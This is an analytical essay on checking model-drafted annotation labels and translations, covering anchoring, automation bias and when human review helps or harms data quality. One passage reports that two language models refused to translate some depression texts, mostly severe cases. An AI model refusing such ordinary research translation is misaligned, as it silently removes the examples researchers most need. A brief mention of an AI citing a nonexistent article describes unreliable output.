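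An annotator working alone picks the label that fits best, while a reviewer decides whether the draft label is acceptable, and more than one label may be acceptable for the same text. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 reviews could reasonably get a 2 or a 3, and that experts working alone would choose each half the time, but the model always picks 3. If the reviewers accept all 200 drafts, no individual label is wrong and the undercorrection rate is zero, but all 200 reviews are labeled 3, instead of the 100 that experts working alone would have given that label.

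In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in comments about the housing market. The labels covered how concerned the writer was, which factors affected affordability, and what the writer thought made things better or worse. People labelled comments alone in the first round, then worked from a language model's drafts in the second. Their agreement with each other rose sharply in the second round, and the mix of labels changed, along with which labels appeared together.

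Francis and colleagues interpret this as an erosion of human subjectivity. The main weakness is that annotators always saw the drafts in the second round, after they had practised. Practice can also raise agreement and change how people use a scheme, and a group that did both rounds without drafts would have shown the size of this effect. The model's own labels did not shift similarly, so the comments themselves are a less likely explanation for the change, but practice could still explain it. Larger experiments on anchoring, including *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), address how far drafts pull people towards the model's answers.

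Whether higher agreement is a loss depends on how the labels will be used. For a company that wants to route complaints to the right department, consistent labels may be more useful than a faithful record of how experts differ. But researchers studying how differently people read the same comment need those differences, and the drafts have removed them.

### The previous review as an anchor

A person's labels can also change when there is no draft. Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, ran 17 experiments with 1,640 crowdworkers, who read food or hotel reviews one at a time and scored each from 1 to 5. In some experiments, everyone began with the most negative reviews, and in others with the most positive. The early reviews influenced the scores people gave later ones.

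The anchor in these experiments is a review that the annotator has just read and scored. No model took part and nobody saw a suggested label, so blind annotation does not prevent this kind of anchoring.

Toker and colleagues took each review's true score to be the average score from many people who had read the reviews in random order. The error is the average distance from that score. It can't reach zero, because annotators must choose whole numbers. If the true score is 3.4, the closest they can get is 3, which is still 0.4 away.

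Toker and colleagues' remedy is a calibration set of three chosen reviews that everyone scores before the 15 that count. They discard the scores for these three, which serve only to give the annotator a balanced starting point. They trained models to predict which opening reviews lead to small errors later, using features such as length, how far the true score is from the ends of the scale, and how much people disagree about it. They then turned the results into selection rules. The chosen set substantially reduced the error compared with both no calibration and three random reviews, and the rules also worked for a new set of reviews in a different domain.

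Three extra reviews add a fair amount of work to a session of 18, but would add almost none to a session of several hundred. Nobody has shown here that the effect lasts that long, or that it is as strong in experts as in crowdworkers. Still, anyone reviewing drafts is exposed to two anchors, the draft on the screen and the reviews before it. Sorting the queue by the model's score would make the anchoring worse, because the reviewer would read all the 5s in a row.

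### One ironic sentence, two drafts

The company with the phone reviews has a model write both the English translation and the score. Suppose a German customer writes *Wieder ein neues Update. Das hat mir gerade noch gefehlt.* The second sentence is an idiom meaning roughly "That's the last thing I needed", though it is literally closer to "That was just what I was missing." A good model would probably translate the idiom correctly, but suppose this one writes "Another new update. That was just what I was missing."

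If the model scores the English draft, it will assign a 5. The score then matches the text, so a reviewer who sees only the English has no reason to doubt either. If the model scores the German instead, it may correctly assign a 1. That score contradicts the English, so a reviewer who can't read German is likely to wrongly change it to 5.

A reviewer who knows German will correct the translation. But if she has already approved the score of 5 because it fitted the draft translation, the dataset will contain "That's the last thing I needed" with a top score. She has to finish the translation first, then judge the label again on the new wording.

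She could also have written "Just what I needed." This keeps the irony, but an English reader who sees only these two short sentences can't tell whether the customer is pleased. The score of 1 matches the customer's opinion but has little support in the English text. A model trained on the dataset won't have the German, so it would learn to classify ordinary satisfaction as a complaint. The first translation is better here because it makes the complaint clear, and the label has to fit the text the team will release.

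A faithful translation can still lose the meaning. In *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation*, Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tweet that says "I'm not a Lohan anymore", a reference to the actress Lindsay Lohan and her public troubles. A Greek or Bengali reader who has never heard of her won't know the writer means that a difficult time is over. There is no mistranslation to correct, but the reviewer can rewrite the sentence, change the label or drop the item.

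### How often labels change in translation

Kabir and colleagues tried to measure this by having six systems translate English tweets labelled for depression or irony, and product reviews with star ratings, into Bengali and Greek. Three language models then labelled each translation by majority vote, and native speakers settled the unclear cases. The table shows how often the new label matched the original. Each range covers all six systems and both languages when the systems were given a plain instruction to translate.

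| Original label | Share with the same label after translation |
|---|---|
| Severe depression | 77.7–88.9% |
| Moderate depression | 53.5–62.2% |
| Mild depression | 46.9–58.7% |
| No depression | 40.4–57.1% |
| Irony that says the opposite of what it means | 47.2–81.8% |
| Irony about a situation | 20.6–33.2% |
| Other irony | 0.5–4.0% |
| No irony | 29.7–64.2% |
| Negative product review | 90.5–96.0% |
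| Neutral product review | 39.5–48.0% |
| Positive product review | 89.5–92.0% |

Translation preserves clear opinions about products well, but not irony or mild depression. However, the errors in these figures could come from translations that changed the meaning or from the three models mislabelling good translations. Kabir and colleagues could have separated the two by labelling the English originals with the same three models, but they did not.

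Mislabelling probably accounts for a large part of the losses. "Other irony" almost vanished whichever system did the translation, which suggests that the labelling models hardly ever chose that label. Product reviews count as neutral if the customer gave three stars, though the text of a three-star review can easily be negative throughout. Native speakers labelled a tenth of the tweets as a check, and their agreement with the models was only fair to moderate. The table is therefore better evidence about automatic translation and labelling combined than about translation alone.

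The individual translations are more convincing. Kabir and colleagues also told the models to translate as a married, educated, middle-class man from the target country would. The results were more idiomatic, but native speakers found that "I feel uneasy" had become something like "this is driving me crazy", and "suicide" had become "dark thoughts". Both translations may read well in Bengali or Greek, but the first sounds more severe than the original and the second less severe, so the original labels no longer fit.

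Two of the systems, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, refused to translate some texts. In the depression data, about 60% of the refused texts were severe cases. A team that drops refusals will lose many of the examples it most needs, and a reviewer who checks only the finished translations won't notice that they are missing.

Human translators shift sentiment too. In *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025) counted emotional words in Russian press conferences and their English translations. The Russian speakers used fewer such words than is usual in Russian, but both the official translation and Google Translate's used about as many as is usual in English. The study was small and counted words without regard to context, so it can't show that any particular label should change. It suggests some caution about copying an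 intensity score from the source text to its translation, even a professional one.

### How the errors add up

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 translations distort the customer's feeling and that the model mislabels 10% of the German originals. If the two kinds of error are independent, 855 items (0.95 × 0.90 × 1,000) have neither error, and the other 145 have at least one.

If the model scores its own English drafts instead, the errors are no longer independent, because a distorted translation tends to produce a matching label. Even a flawless reviewer who reads only the English would leave 50 of the 1,000 labels wrong, because they would fit the translation but not what the customer felt. Finding those errors requires comparing the translations with the German.

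Those 50 items are harmless for training an English sentiment model, since each label fits its English sentence, but they are wrong as evidence of what German customers think of the phone. A company that wants to use the dataset for both purposes can store two labels for each item, one that an expert gave the German original and one based on the final English, and look at the items where the two labels differ.

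## Does correcting drafts save time without lowering quality?

The case for correcting drafts is fairly strong and predates language models. In 1990 the Penn Treebank's founders were planning a corpus of about five million words and had to decide how to label each word's class (noun, adjective, past participle and so on). In *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English*, Marcus, Santorini and Magerman (1990) had four annotators with graduate training in linguistics label four texts by hand, then correct a program's labels for four others.

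Tagging by hand took about 40 minutes per 1,000 words, twice as long as correcting drafts. Two people disagreed on an average of 7.2% of words when tagging by hand and 4.1% when correcting. Measured against a carefully checked answer key, the average error rate was 5.4% by hand and 4.0% with drafts, and the medians were 5.7% and 3.4%. The drafts themselves differed from the key on 7.8% of words, so correction removed about half of the differences. The project went on to correct over 400,000 words this way.

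The gain in speed is large, but the gain in accuracy may not be real. Everyone tagged by hand first and corrected drafts second, so they had more practice by the time they corrected. The texts they tagged by hand also seem to have been harder, because the program's output differed from the key on 9.6% of words there. The annotators differed from the key 56% as often as the program did when they tagged by hand and 51% as often when they corrected, which is nearly the same. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests the drafts made anyone less accurate.

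### How good does a draft have to be?

Twenty years later, *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) tested drafts of different quality on the Penn Treebank. Fort and Sagot trained eight versions of one tagging program on 10 to nearly 38,000 sentences, and their accuracy ranged from 66.5% to 96.4%. Two annotators then corrected the output. Both knew some linguistics but had little experience with the Penn Treebank's 36 labels.

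One annotator took about 7.5 minutes to tag ten sentences by hand, and the other took 11.5. Both took about 2.5 minutes when they corrected drafts from the best tagger. Practice doesn't explain the difference, since they had corrected hundreds of sentences before they did the hand tagging.

More surprisingly, only the worst tagger slowed reviewers down noticeably. Drafts with 81.6% accuracy took about as long to correct as drafts with 96.4% accuracy. Fort and Sagot's explanation is that reviewers have to read every sentence however good the draft is, so reading takes up most of the time once errors are few enough. The tagger with 81.6% accuracy was trained on only 50 sentences, so a project in a language with no existing tools could start using drafts almost at once.

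The effect on accuracy was less uniform. The table shows how many words each annotator labelled correctly, first by hand and later when correcting drafts of the same sentences.

| Annotator | Accuracy of the tagger | By hand | Correcting drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 96.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Stronger | 81.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Weaker | 96.4% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Weaker | 81.6% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

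The weaker annotator gained three points when correcting the best tagger's drafts, but that tagger was already more accurate than the annotator. The corrected labels were only slightly better than the tagger's usual output, so most of the improvement may have come from the tagger. The stronger annotator got worse when correcting the poor tagger's drafts. Fort and Sagot found this annotator's mistakes so obvious that they blamed a lapse in concentration, and both annotators said they had concentrated more without a draft.

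The kind of error changed too. The stronger annotator made more random errors when annotating by hand and more systematic ones when correcting drafts from the best tagger, such as labelling a past participle as an adjective, a mistake the tagger also tended to make. This difference can matter more than the total number of errors, because random errors partly cancel out when a model trains on the data, but the model can learn a wrong rule from repeated ones.

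These results are based on very few words. Each row of the table covers 25 sentences, a little over 500 words, so the stronger annotator's 2.3-point drop is about 12 words and the weaker one's gain is about 15. The past participle example is based on four words. The annotators had also seen the sentences before, which may have helped them the second time. Two people are not enough to conclude that drafts help novices and harm experts, but the result is a good reason to look at reviewers individually, since an average could hide opposite effects.

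### A better-controlled test

*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2022) avoided several of these problems. Four annotators marked which word each word in a Czech sentence depends on and in what role, such as subject or object. For each text, two of them annotated from scratch and the other two corrected a parser's draft. The people who had written the guidelines then settled the disagreements among all four versions to produce the answer key, so the drafts had no special influence on it.

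Without other aids, the annotators got 95.0% of words right when correcting drafts and 94.5% when working from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures were higher than the parser's. Working from scratch took 801 minutes and correcting drafts took 471, so working from scratch took about 1.7 times as long. Across all rounds, including those where annotators could also consult automatic checks or a second analysis of the sentence, it took about 1.4 times as long. For the full project of two million words, Mikulová and colleagues estimated that drafts and aids together would save about 2,000 hours on each pass through the corpus.

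Annotators also agreed more when they worked from drafts. Kappa for the roles rose from 0.96 to 0.99, although accuracy hardly changed. Mikulová and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the influence of the drafts. This is a mild case of the problem Beck warned about, in which a shared draft raises agreement without making the labels more correct.

The drafts in these experiments came from taggers and parsers. *Pre-annotation Matters* (Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff, 2025) added a language model, Mistral Large from 2024, to a set of drafting systems for Alsatian, a group of Germanic dialects in eastern France with no standard spelling. Each draft came from a randomly chosen system. Working separately, two native speakers with linguistics degrees corrected the word classes and sentence structure, then met to agree on a final version.

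Mistral got 89% of word classes right, but only 45% of the links between words were both correct and correctly labelled. The annotators changed far more of this structure than of the word classes. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that the annotators adapted their effort to the quality of the drafts instead of accepting everything.

That seems right, but the adaptation was incomplete. Working alone, the annotators changed about 8% of Mistral's word classes, but the final version shows that 11% were wrong, so at least three in ten of the wrong word classes must have survived the first correction. By the same calculation, at least about one in eleven structural errors survived. Bernhard and colleagues suspect that the annotators relied too much on Mistral's word classes because they looked good enough. Some of the apparent misses may be cases where the pair settled on a rule only when they met.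 The study also had no annotators working from scratch, so it can't show whether the drafts saved time or changed the quality.

### How much time do language-model drafts save?

Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to checking sentiment labels. In *AnnoABSA*, they asked eight experienced annotators to label each opinion in restaurant reviews by marking the feature discussed, its category, the words expressing the opinion and the polarity. Each person labelled 50 examples with drafts from Gemma 3 27B and 50 without, on different days and in varying order. With drafts, the average time per example fell by 30.5%, from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. The study did not measure the quality of the labels, and although some of the time saved may have been unnecessary typing and clicking, some may have been thinking that the task required.

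Translators saved a similar amount of time in a much larger trial. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned 300 professional translators to work with one of 13 language models or with none. They translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and experienced translators graded the results from 1 to 7. Access to a model cut the average time by 31.1%, from about 10 minutes to just under 7. The average grade rose from 4.51 to 4.71, but this difference could be due to chance.

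Stronger models helped more. For each tenfold increase in training computation, translators took 12.3% less time and their grades rose by a quarter of a point. Translators who had been slow on a first task without a model gained much more from this increase than those who had been fast. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the saving today may well be larger. Translators could use the model however they liked, so the trial measures the value of having a model available, which differs slightly from the value of correcting a finished draft.

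In *GAIDA*, Mesabah, Elhosary and colleagues (2026) report that drafts cut the time for labelling the fields on scanned forms by 68% and on shop receipts by 74%, although 13 to 21% of the draft labels were wrong. But a single annotator did all the work, labelling the same images first by hand and then with drafts a week later. The correct answers were also visible throughout, so the annotator only had to make the drafts match them, whereas an ordinary reviewer has to work out which drafts are wrong. The savings therefore apply to fixing known errors, and the experiment can't show how many errors a reviewer would miss.

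*CitiLink-Minutes* (Campos, 2026) reports that using a language model to draft the metadata for town council minutes saved roughly two hours per document. Linguistics students did the annotation, and a curator checked each document afterwards.

Drafts don't always save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found no saving from model suggestions on subjective labels. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025), five annotators marked which situation each word in a Brazilian news report evokes, such as buying or moving, and who or what plays each part in it. The average time per sentence fell only from 15.0 to 13.0 minutes, and it did not fall in 7 of the 12 documents. The annotators accepted just 6.6% of the drafts unchanged. The drafting system dates from 2021 and used an older language model, so this is evidence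 about correcting poor drafts, not about what current models can do.

That experiment also suggests that faster annotation can be less complete. The document with the largest time saving, from 19.2 to 3.2 minutes per sentence, also had the largest fall in completeness, from 93% of the required parts marked to 72%. Different annotators worked on each document with and without drafts, so differences between them may explain part of both changes.

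Draft quality matters a lot when the drafts start out poor. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a project on the grammar of medieval Latin documents in which annotation improved the parser over nine rounds. The share of words needing correction fell from 54.3% to between 14 and 18%, and the time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes to 0.50. Most of the speedup came in about the first four rounds, much as Fort and Sagot's results would predict. Better drafts can't be the whole explanation, because the time fell by a factor of five while the corrections fell by a factor of less than four. Practice probably helped, or the later sentences were easier.

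### When does a review improve the drafts?

Most of these experiments compare correcting drafts with working by hand. When models are good, a team can also keep the drafts as they are. Whether a review improves on that depends on three quantities from earlier: the share of drafts that are wrong (e), the undercorrection rate (u) and the overcorrection rate (o).

A reviewer fixes e(1 − u) of all drafts and spoils (1 − e)o of them. The review lowers the error rate only if the first number is larger:

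e(1 − u) > (1 − e)o

Dividing both sides by (1 − e)(1 − u) gives

e / (1 − e) > o / (1 − u)

The left side is the odds that a draft is wrong, and the right side depends only on the reviewer. For the earlier reviewer, with u at 30% and o at 5%, the right side is 0.05 / 0.70. That is one wrong draft for every 14 right ones, the same 6.7% threshold given earlier. The table shows what happens to 1,000 drafts above and below that threshold, rounded to whole drafts.

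| Wrong before review | Errors fixed | Errors added | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 70 | 45 | 75 |
| 67 (6.7%) | 47 | 47 | 67 |
| 20 (2%) | 14 | 49 | 55 |
| 10 (1%) | 7 | 50 | 53 |

When 2% of the draft labels are wrong, the review makes the data worse but could still look like a success. Suppose the same expert gets 6% of labels wrong when working by hand. Correcting drafts is then faster and slightly more accurate than working by hand, which is the result most of the experiments above were testing for. But leaving the drafts alone would have been much more accurate than either.

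Reducing needless changes usually helps more than catching more errors. Halving u, the share of errors the reviewer misses, to 15% lowers the break-even point from 6.7% to 5.6%, while halving o, the share of correct drafts the reviewer spoils, to 2.5% lowers it to 3.4%. A reviewer who catches every error but still spoils 5% of correct drafts does more harm than good when fewer than 4.8% of drafts are wrong.

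The condition counts all errors equally. A reviewer who corrects 5s that should be 1s but sometimes changes a correct 2 to a 3 may improve the dataset even while increasing the number of wrong labels. A company that cares about the size of errors should therefore weight them by size. If a tenth of the corrections replace one wrong answer with another, the break-even point rises from 6.7% to about 7.4%.

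### What changes as models improve?

The better the drafts, the more careful a reviewer has to be about changing them. If a reviewer leaves 30% of wrong drafts wrong (u), review reduces errors only if the share of right drafts they spoil (o) stays below 7.8% when 10% of drafts are wrong, below 1.4% when 2% are wrong, and below 0.35% when 0.5% are wrong. A reviewer who spoils 1% of right drafts would reduce errors in the second case and add errors in the third.

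Each correction also takes more of the expert's time when fewer drafts are wrong. At the 24.2 seconds per example that Hellwig and colleagues measured, reviewing 1,000 drafts takes nearly seven hours. If 10% of the drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of those, each corrected error takes about six minutes. If 2% are wrong, each takes almost half an hour, not counting any correct drafts the reviewer makes worse. A better model doesn't shorten the review much, because the reviewer still has to read every draft.

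These figures are not a reason for experts to stop reviewing, because the 30% and 5% are invented and real reviewers can do much better. In Fort and Sagot's experiment, 1.8% of the stronger annotator's labels were wrong after correcting the best tagger's drafts. Even if all of those errors had been spoiled drafts, o would have been below 2%. The weaker annotator's o can't have been much above 3%. By the same reasoning, the average o in the Penn Treebank's original test was below about 4.4%. The true rates were probably below these limits, since some of the remaining errors must have been mistakes in the drafts that the annotators missed.

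Those limits apply to word classes, where the guidelines settle most cases. With sentiment, a reviewer can more easily change a correct label to a wrong one, especially when labelling a mixed review. For translations, the reviewer's background also matters. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators made about 8 edits per 100 words of specialised text, while experts in language technology made over 10 more. The study suggests that the translators were more used to following post-editing guidelines. Many of the extra edits may be harmless rewording, which doesn't count towards o, but each one could introduce a mistake.

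The share of wrong drafts varies even more than the reviewers do. In the Maithili dataset, nearly all of ChatGPT's written reasons needed revision, so hardly any reviewer could have made them worse on balance. A current model makes few mistakes when deciding whether a plainly worded product review is positive or negative. One project can include both kinds of task. A model might translate German phone reviews very well but score the sarcastic ones unreliably, so the company shouldn't use a single average error rate to decide whether having people check the drafts is worthwhile.

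The rates can also depend on each other. A reviewer who rarely meets a wrong draft may start to trust the model, which lowers o but raises u. A reviewer who has just found several errors may trust it less, with the opposite effect. The break-even point calculated from one batch is therefore only a guide to the next, particularly if the model has changed.

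## Why do reviewers, including experts, accept wrong drafts?

The reviewer who accepts a 4 for the crashing phone may be careless or may have chosen to check less. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI tools, participants checked more or less depending on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some deliberately checked less because the task didn't deserve more effort. Others realised only later that they had stopped checking, including one whose AI had cited an article that did not exist. Participants also described staying busy with an AI without thinking about what it produced, so a reviewer may click often without reading much.

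### What makes people click "accept"?

Beck and colleagues borrow four explanations from survey research, where one person checks the code another gave to an answer.

One explanation is that reviewers want to save effort. Accepting the draft rating of 4 for the phone review takes a click, while working out that it should be a 2 means rereading the review and the guidelines. Reviewers also use rules of thumb. If the first few drafts were right, a reviewer may decide that the model is reliable and stop judging each case separately. People also accept more from a source they like or consider competent, regardless of the quality of the particular draft. Finally, people expect a system to behave logically. A reviewer who knows that the model struggles with sarcasm may study the sarcastic reviews closely but accept a wrong label on a plain one, where the model had no apparent reason to fail. Beck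 and colleagues did not test this last explanation because they could not observe what their participants expected.

Divided attention may also lead reviewers to accept wrong drafts. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier studies and found that complacency sets in when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone who corrects a translation and a sentiment score on the same screen is in roughly that position. But divided attention can't be the only cause. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stuck on Suggestions* that automation bias also appears when people have only one task, perhaps because the machine's output is hard to verify.

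Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2012 review of medical studies by Goddard and colleagues, which suggested that inexperience, overconfidence, mental load, trust in the system and screen design may influence automation bias. Later research has not settled which of these matter consistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls people's preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias, and says the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

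Trust in the model and the wish to save effort are hard to separate in practice. A reviewer who trusts the model has a good reason to save effort, and both look the same to an observer.

### Are errors harder to catch when they are rare?

People who search X-rays or luggage miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. When reviewers check drafts, the targets are wrong drafts, which become rarer as models improve. If the effect carries over, reviewers will miss a larger share of the wrong drafts from a better model, which raises the undercorrection rate.

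The effect can be large in ordinary labelling. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, and the students knew this, they missed an average of 51.1% of those images.

Adding more people made things worse. If each person is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability

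p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is smaller than p whenever p is below one half. Students who missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells were right about them 48.9% of the time, and a majority vote of three such people would be right about 48.4% of the time. With seven votes, the miss rate in the experiment rose further. Voting cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but here most people leaned the same way.

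Nobody in that experiment saw a model's answer. The closest test using model output is *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024). Online participants looked for a perfect T among ten letters; the others were Ts with an off-centre crossbar. A simulated model drew a box around the letter it identified as the target. In six groups totalling 208 people, the model was right on 50% to 95% of the images.

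In some images with no target, the box surrounded a wrong letter. Participants had only to look inside the box to see the mistake, and nearly all did when the model was often wrong. They missed significantly more of these mistakes when the model was right 95% of the time than when it was right half the time. The prevalence effect predicts this, but each person in the 95% group was shown only two such mistakes. A follow-up with 587 people and models that were 70%, 80% or 90% accurate found a trend in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. The effect probably exists in draft checking, but its size is unknown, and neither experiment involved experts or text.

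People's beliefs about a model's accuracy may matter as much as its true error rate. Among participants whose model was right half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy gave the right answer on 67% of its errors, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. But the causation could run the other way, since people who miss a model's errors will think it makes fewer than it does.

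Checking less when errors are rare can also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when this is so for company accounts. Looking up all nine lines of a statement takes 27 minutes, and a missed error wastes 10 hours (600 minutes), so checking every line saves time only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of statements contain an error. In the paper's experiment, an AI model acting as the reviewer looked up more lines when it was told that errors were more common. That isn't evidence about people. Human reviewers do face a similar calculation, except that they spend the checking time themselves and somebody else usually bears the consequences of a missed error.

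### An experiment with emissions tables

Beck and colleagues tested effort, first impressions and attitudes as possible explanations in a study of 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Each person used the screens described earlier to check greenhouse gas figures from ten company tables. The researchers wrote these figures by hand and presented them as AI output, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Experts had already established the right answers.

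The same three tables always came first, followed by the other seven in random order. Only those seven counted towards the results, and four of them came with a wrong figure. Three factors varied at random, giving eight groups.

| What varied | The two versions | Effect on the seven scored tables |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed to reject a figure | Mark it incorrect, or mark it and also type the right value | With typing: fewer corrections, more wrong figures accepted, fewer right figures rejected |
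| The first three figures | All right, or all wrong | No clear effect |
| Pay | Flat fee, or a possible £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth | No clear effect |

The abstract emphasises that requiring a correction reduced engagement and led people to accept more wrong suggestions. In the results section, people who had to type a corrected value also rejected fewer right figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Accuracy did not differ in a regression that adjusted for personal characteristics and time spent. The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to object to a figure, whether it was right or wrong.

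Whether that reluctance does harm depends on how many drafts are wrong. Overall accuracy rose by two points even though only three of the seven scored figures were right, so people must have rejected right figures at least about five points less often. In a project where 19 of 20 drafts are right, that improvement would easily outweigh the extra misses. But people got full credit for marking a wrong figure incorrect, whatever value they typed in its place, so the accuracy score doesn't show how good the corrected data would have been.

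Surprisingly, three wrong figures in the first three tables did not make people noticeably more suspicious of the next seven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites other research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour. Ten tables may be too few to show such an effect, and a reviewer with several hundred drafts has more time to form an opinion and to get tired. A one-in-ten chance of a £0.75 bonus may not have tempted anyone, or people may already have been trying as hard as they could.

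Attitudes towards AI made more difference. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after the adjustments. The participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the more favourable half. Attitudes predicted performance even though the task was only to find a number in a table. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so some other trait may explain the link.

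When participants accepted a wrong figure, it seems more likely that they missed the error than that they sensed a problem and let it pass. They spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 on tables with a right one. If they had often sensed a problem, they would probably have spent longer on the tables with a wrong figure.

### Which errors get through?

The participants caught 82% of the figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell, such as one for the wrong year. They caught only 31% of the errors that required knowing the rules on what counts as a valid figure, less than the 50% that random guessing would have caught, even though every screen listed those rules.

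Misunderstanding the rules explains the 31% better than automation bias does, because it also explains a result in another table. The AI's figure for BlackBerry was right, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure, and the 79% who overruled the AI can hardly have been deferring to it. The experiment had no group that worked without drafts, so it can't show how many people would have made the same mistakes on their own.

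The errors in the phone review would probably divide in a similar way. Almost anyone would notice a score of 44 on a five-point scale. But a reviewer would notice that a score of 4 is wrong only if they remembered that repeated crashes outweigh a nice screen, and that "eventually" is wrong only if they knew what *eventuell* means. An attentive, sceptical reviewer without that knowledge can still approve both.

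Omissions are a different problem because nothing on the screen marks what is missing. In the letter experiment, participants found fewer than 70% of the Ts that the model missed, regardless of the model's accuracy. A separate group who searched without a model found about 74%. The groups came from slightly different pools of workers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people were less likely to look where the model had drawn no box. A sentiment reviewer faces the same problem when the draft labels the battery and the display but not the crashes.

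*EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, found a smaller gap between the two kinds of error. Experts disagreed with 51% of planted false positives, where the system wrongly reported something, and 40% of planted false negatives, where it wrongly failed to. Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians review AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, only about a quarter to a third of each, according to the summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

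### Do experts resist better?

Those physicians presumably knew enough medicine to recognise the errors, so knowledge alone is not enough to catch them. Rosbach and colleagues looked more closely at what happens when a machine disagrees with an expert's opinion.

Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 people who work in pathology, more than half with over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without help. After a two-week break, they judged the same images again, this time with estimates from an AI system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on the rest. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum needed for a certain kind of DNA sequencing.

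In 67 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, the expert crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. Of these switches, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, divided by all 560 assessments. Those 560 include cases where no such switch was possible because the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. Suppose that in 152 of the 560 cases, the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. The experts would then have switched in 38 of 152 cases, or 25%. The 152 is invented, but any realistic number gives a rate above 7%. The 7% is therefore not an undercorrection rate, and it doesn't mean that pathologists resist bad advice 93% of the time. The same caution applies to the 6 to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues quote from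 Goddard's review for other medical fields.

There is also reason to think that the AI caused fewer than 67 switches. Estimates of tumour cells by eye are notoriously inconsistent, so an expert who says 23% today might say 27% in two weeks even without the AI. Nobody repeated the task without it to see how often that happens.

Although the harmful switches outnumbered the helpful ones, the estimates' average distance from the true percentage fell from 14.4 points to 12.0. Both happened because the experts usually moved only part of the way towards the AI's number, on average about half the distance. If an image has 22% tumour cells, and the expert first says 20% and the AI says 40%, moving halfway gives 30%, which turns a correct verdict into a wrong one even though the expert never accepted the AI's answer. But most shifts don't change whether the verdict is correct, and many bring the estimate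 closer to the truth.

This is anchoring, and it can be reasonable. If you think an adviser is as good as you are and has judged the case independently, it makes sense to average the two opinions. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though not as far. Linguists who correct parser output are drawn towards it in a similar way, as the rise in agreement among the Czech annotators suggested.

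Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The experts made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but their estimates in those cases were 27.8 points from the truth with it and 19.4 without it. Time pressure also increased their reliance on the AI overall, moving their estimates 54% of the way towards the AI's, compared with 48% without the countdown.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Going from under five years of experience to over 15 corresponds to a substantial drop in reliance, about 0.18 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer. However, only two of the 28 participants had under five years of experience. Relying less on the AI also doesn't mean being better at telling good advice from bad, since a senior pathologist who discounts all of the AI's advice will miss some good advice as well as avoid some errors.

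### Does it matter that the draft came from a machine?

In the pathology experiment, the advice always came from an AI, so a colleague's wrong estimate might have been just as persuasive. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four right answers, which made the fair grade 8 and the suggestion too harsh. Others saw only one, which made the fair grade 2 and the suggestion too lenient. The researchers attributed the suggestion, again at random, to either "a colleague" or "an algorithmic grading system". The teachers then gave their own grade.

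When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' grades ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 points if it came from the AI. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. Goulas and colleagues report that the gap for harsh suggestions was 22% larger with the AI label. That figure comes from an estimated difference of 0.30 points, after adjusting for the teachers' background and region. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

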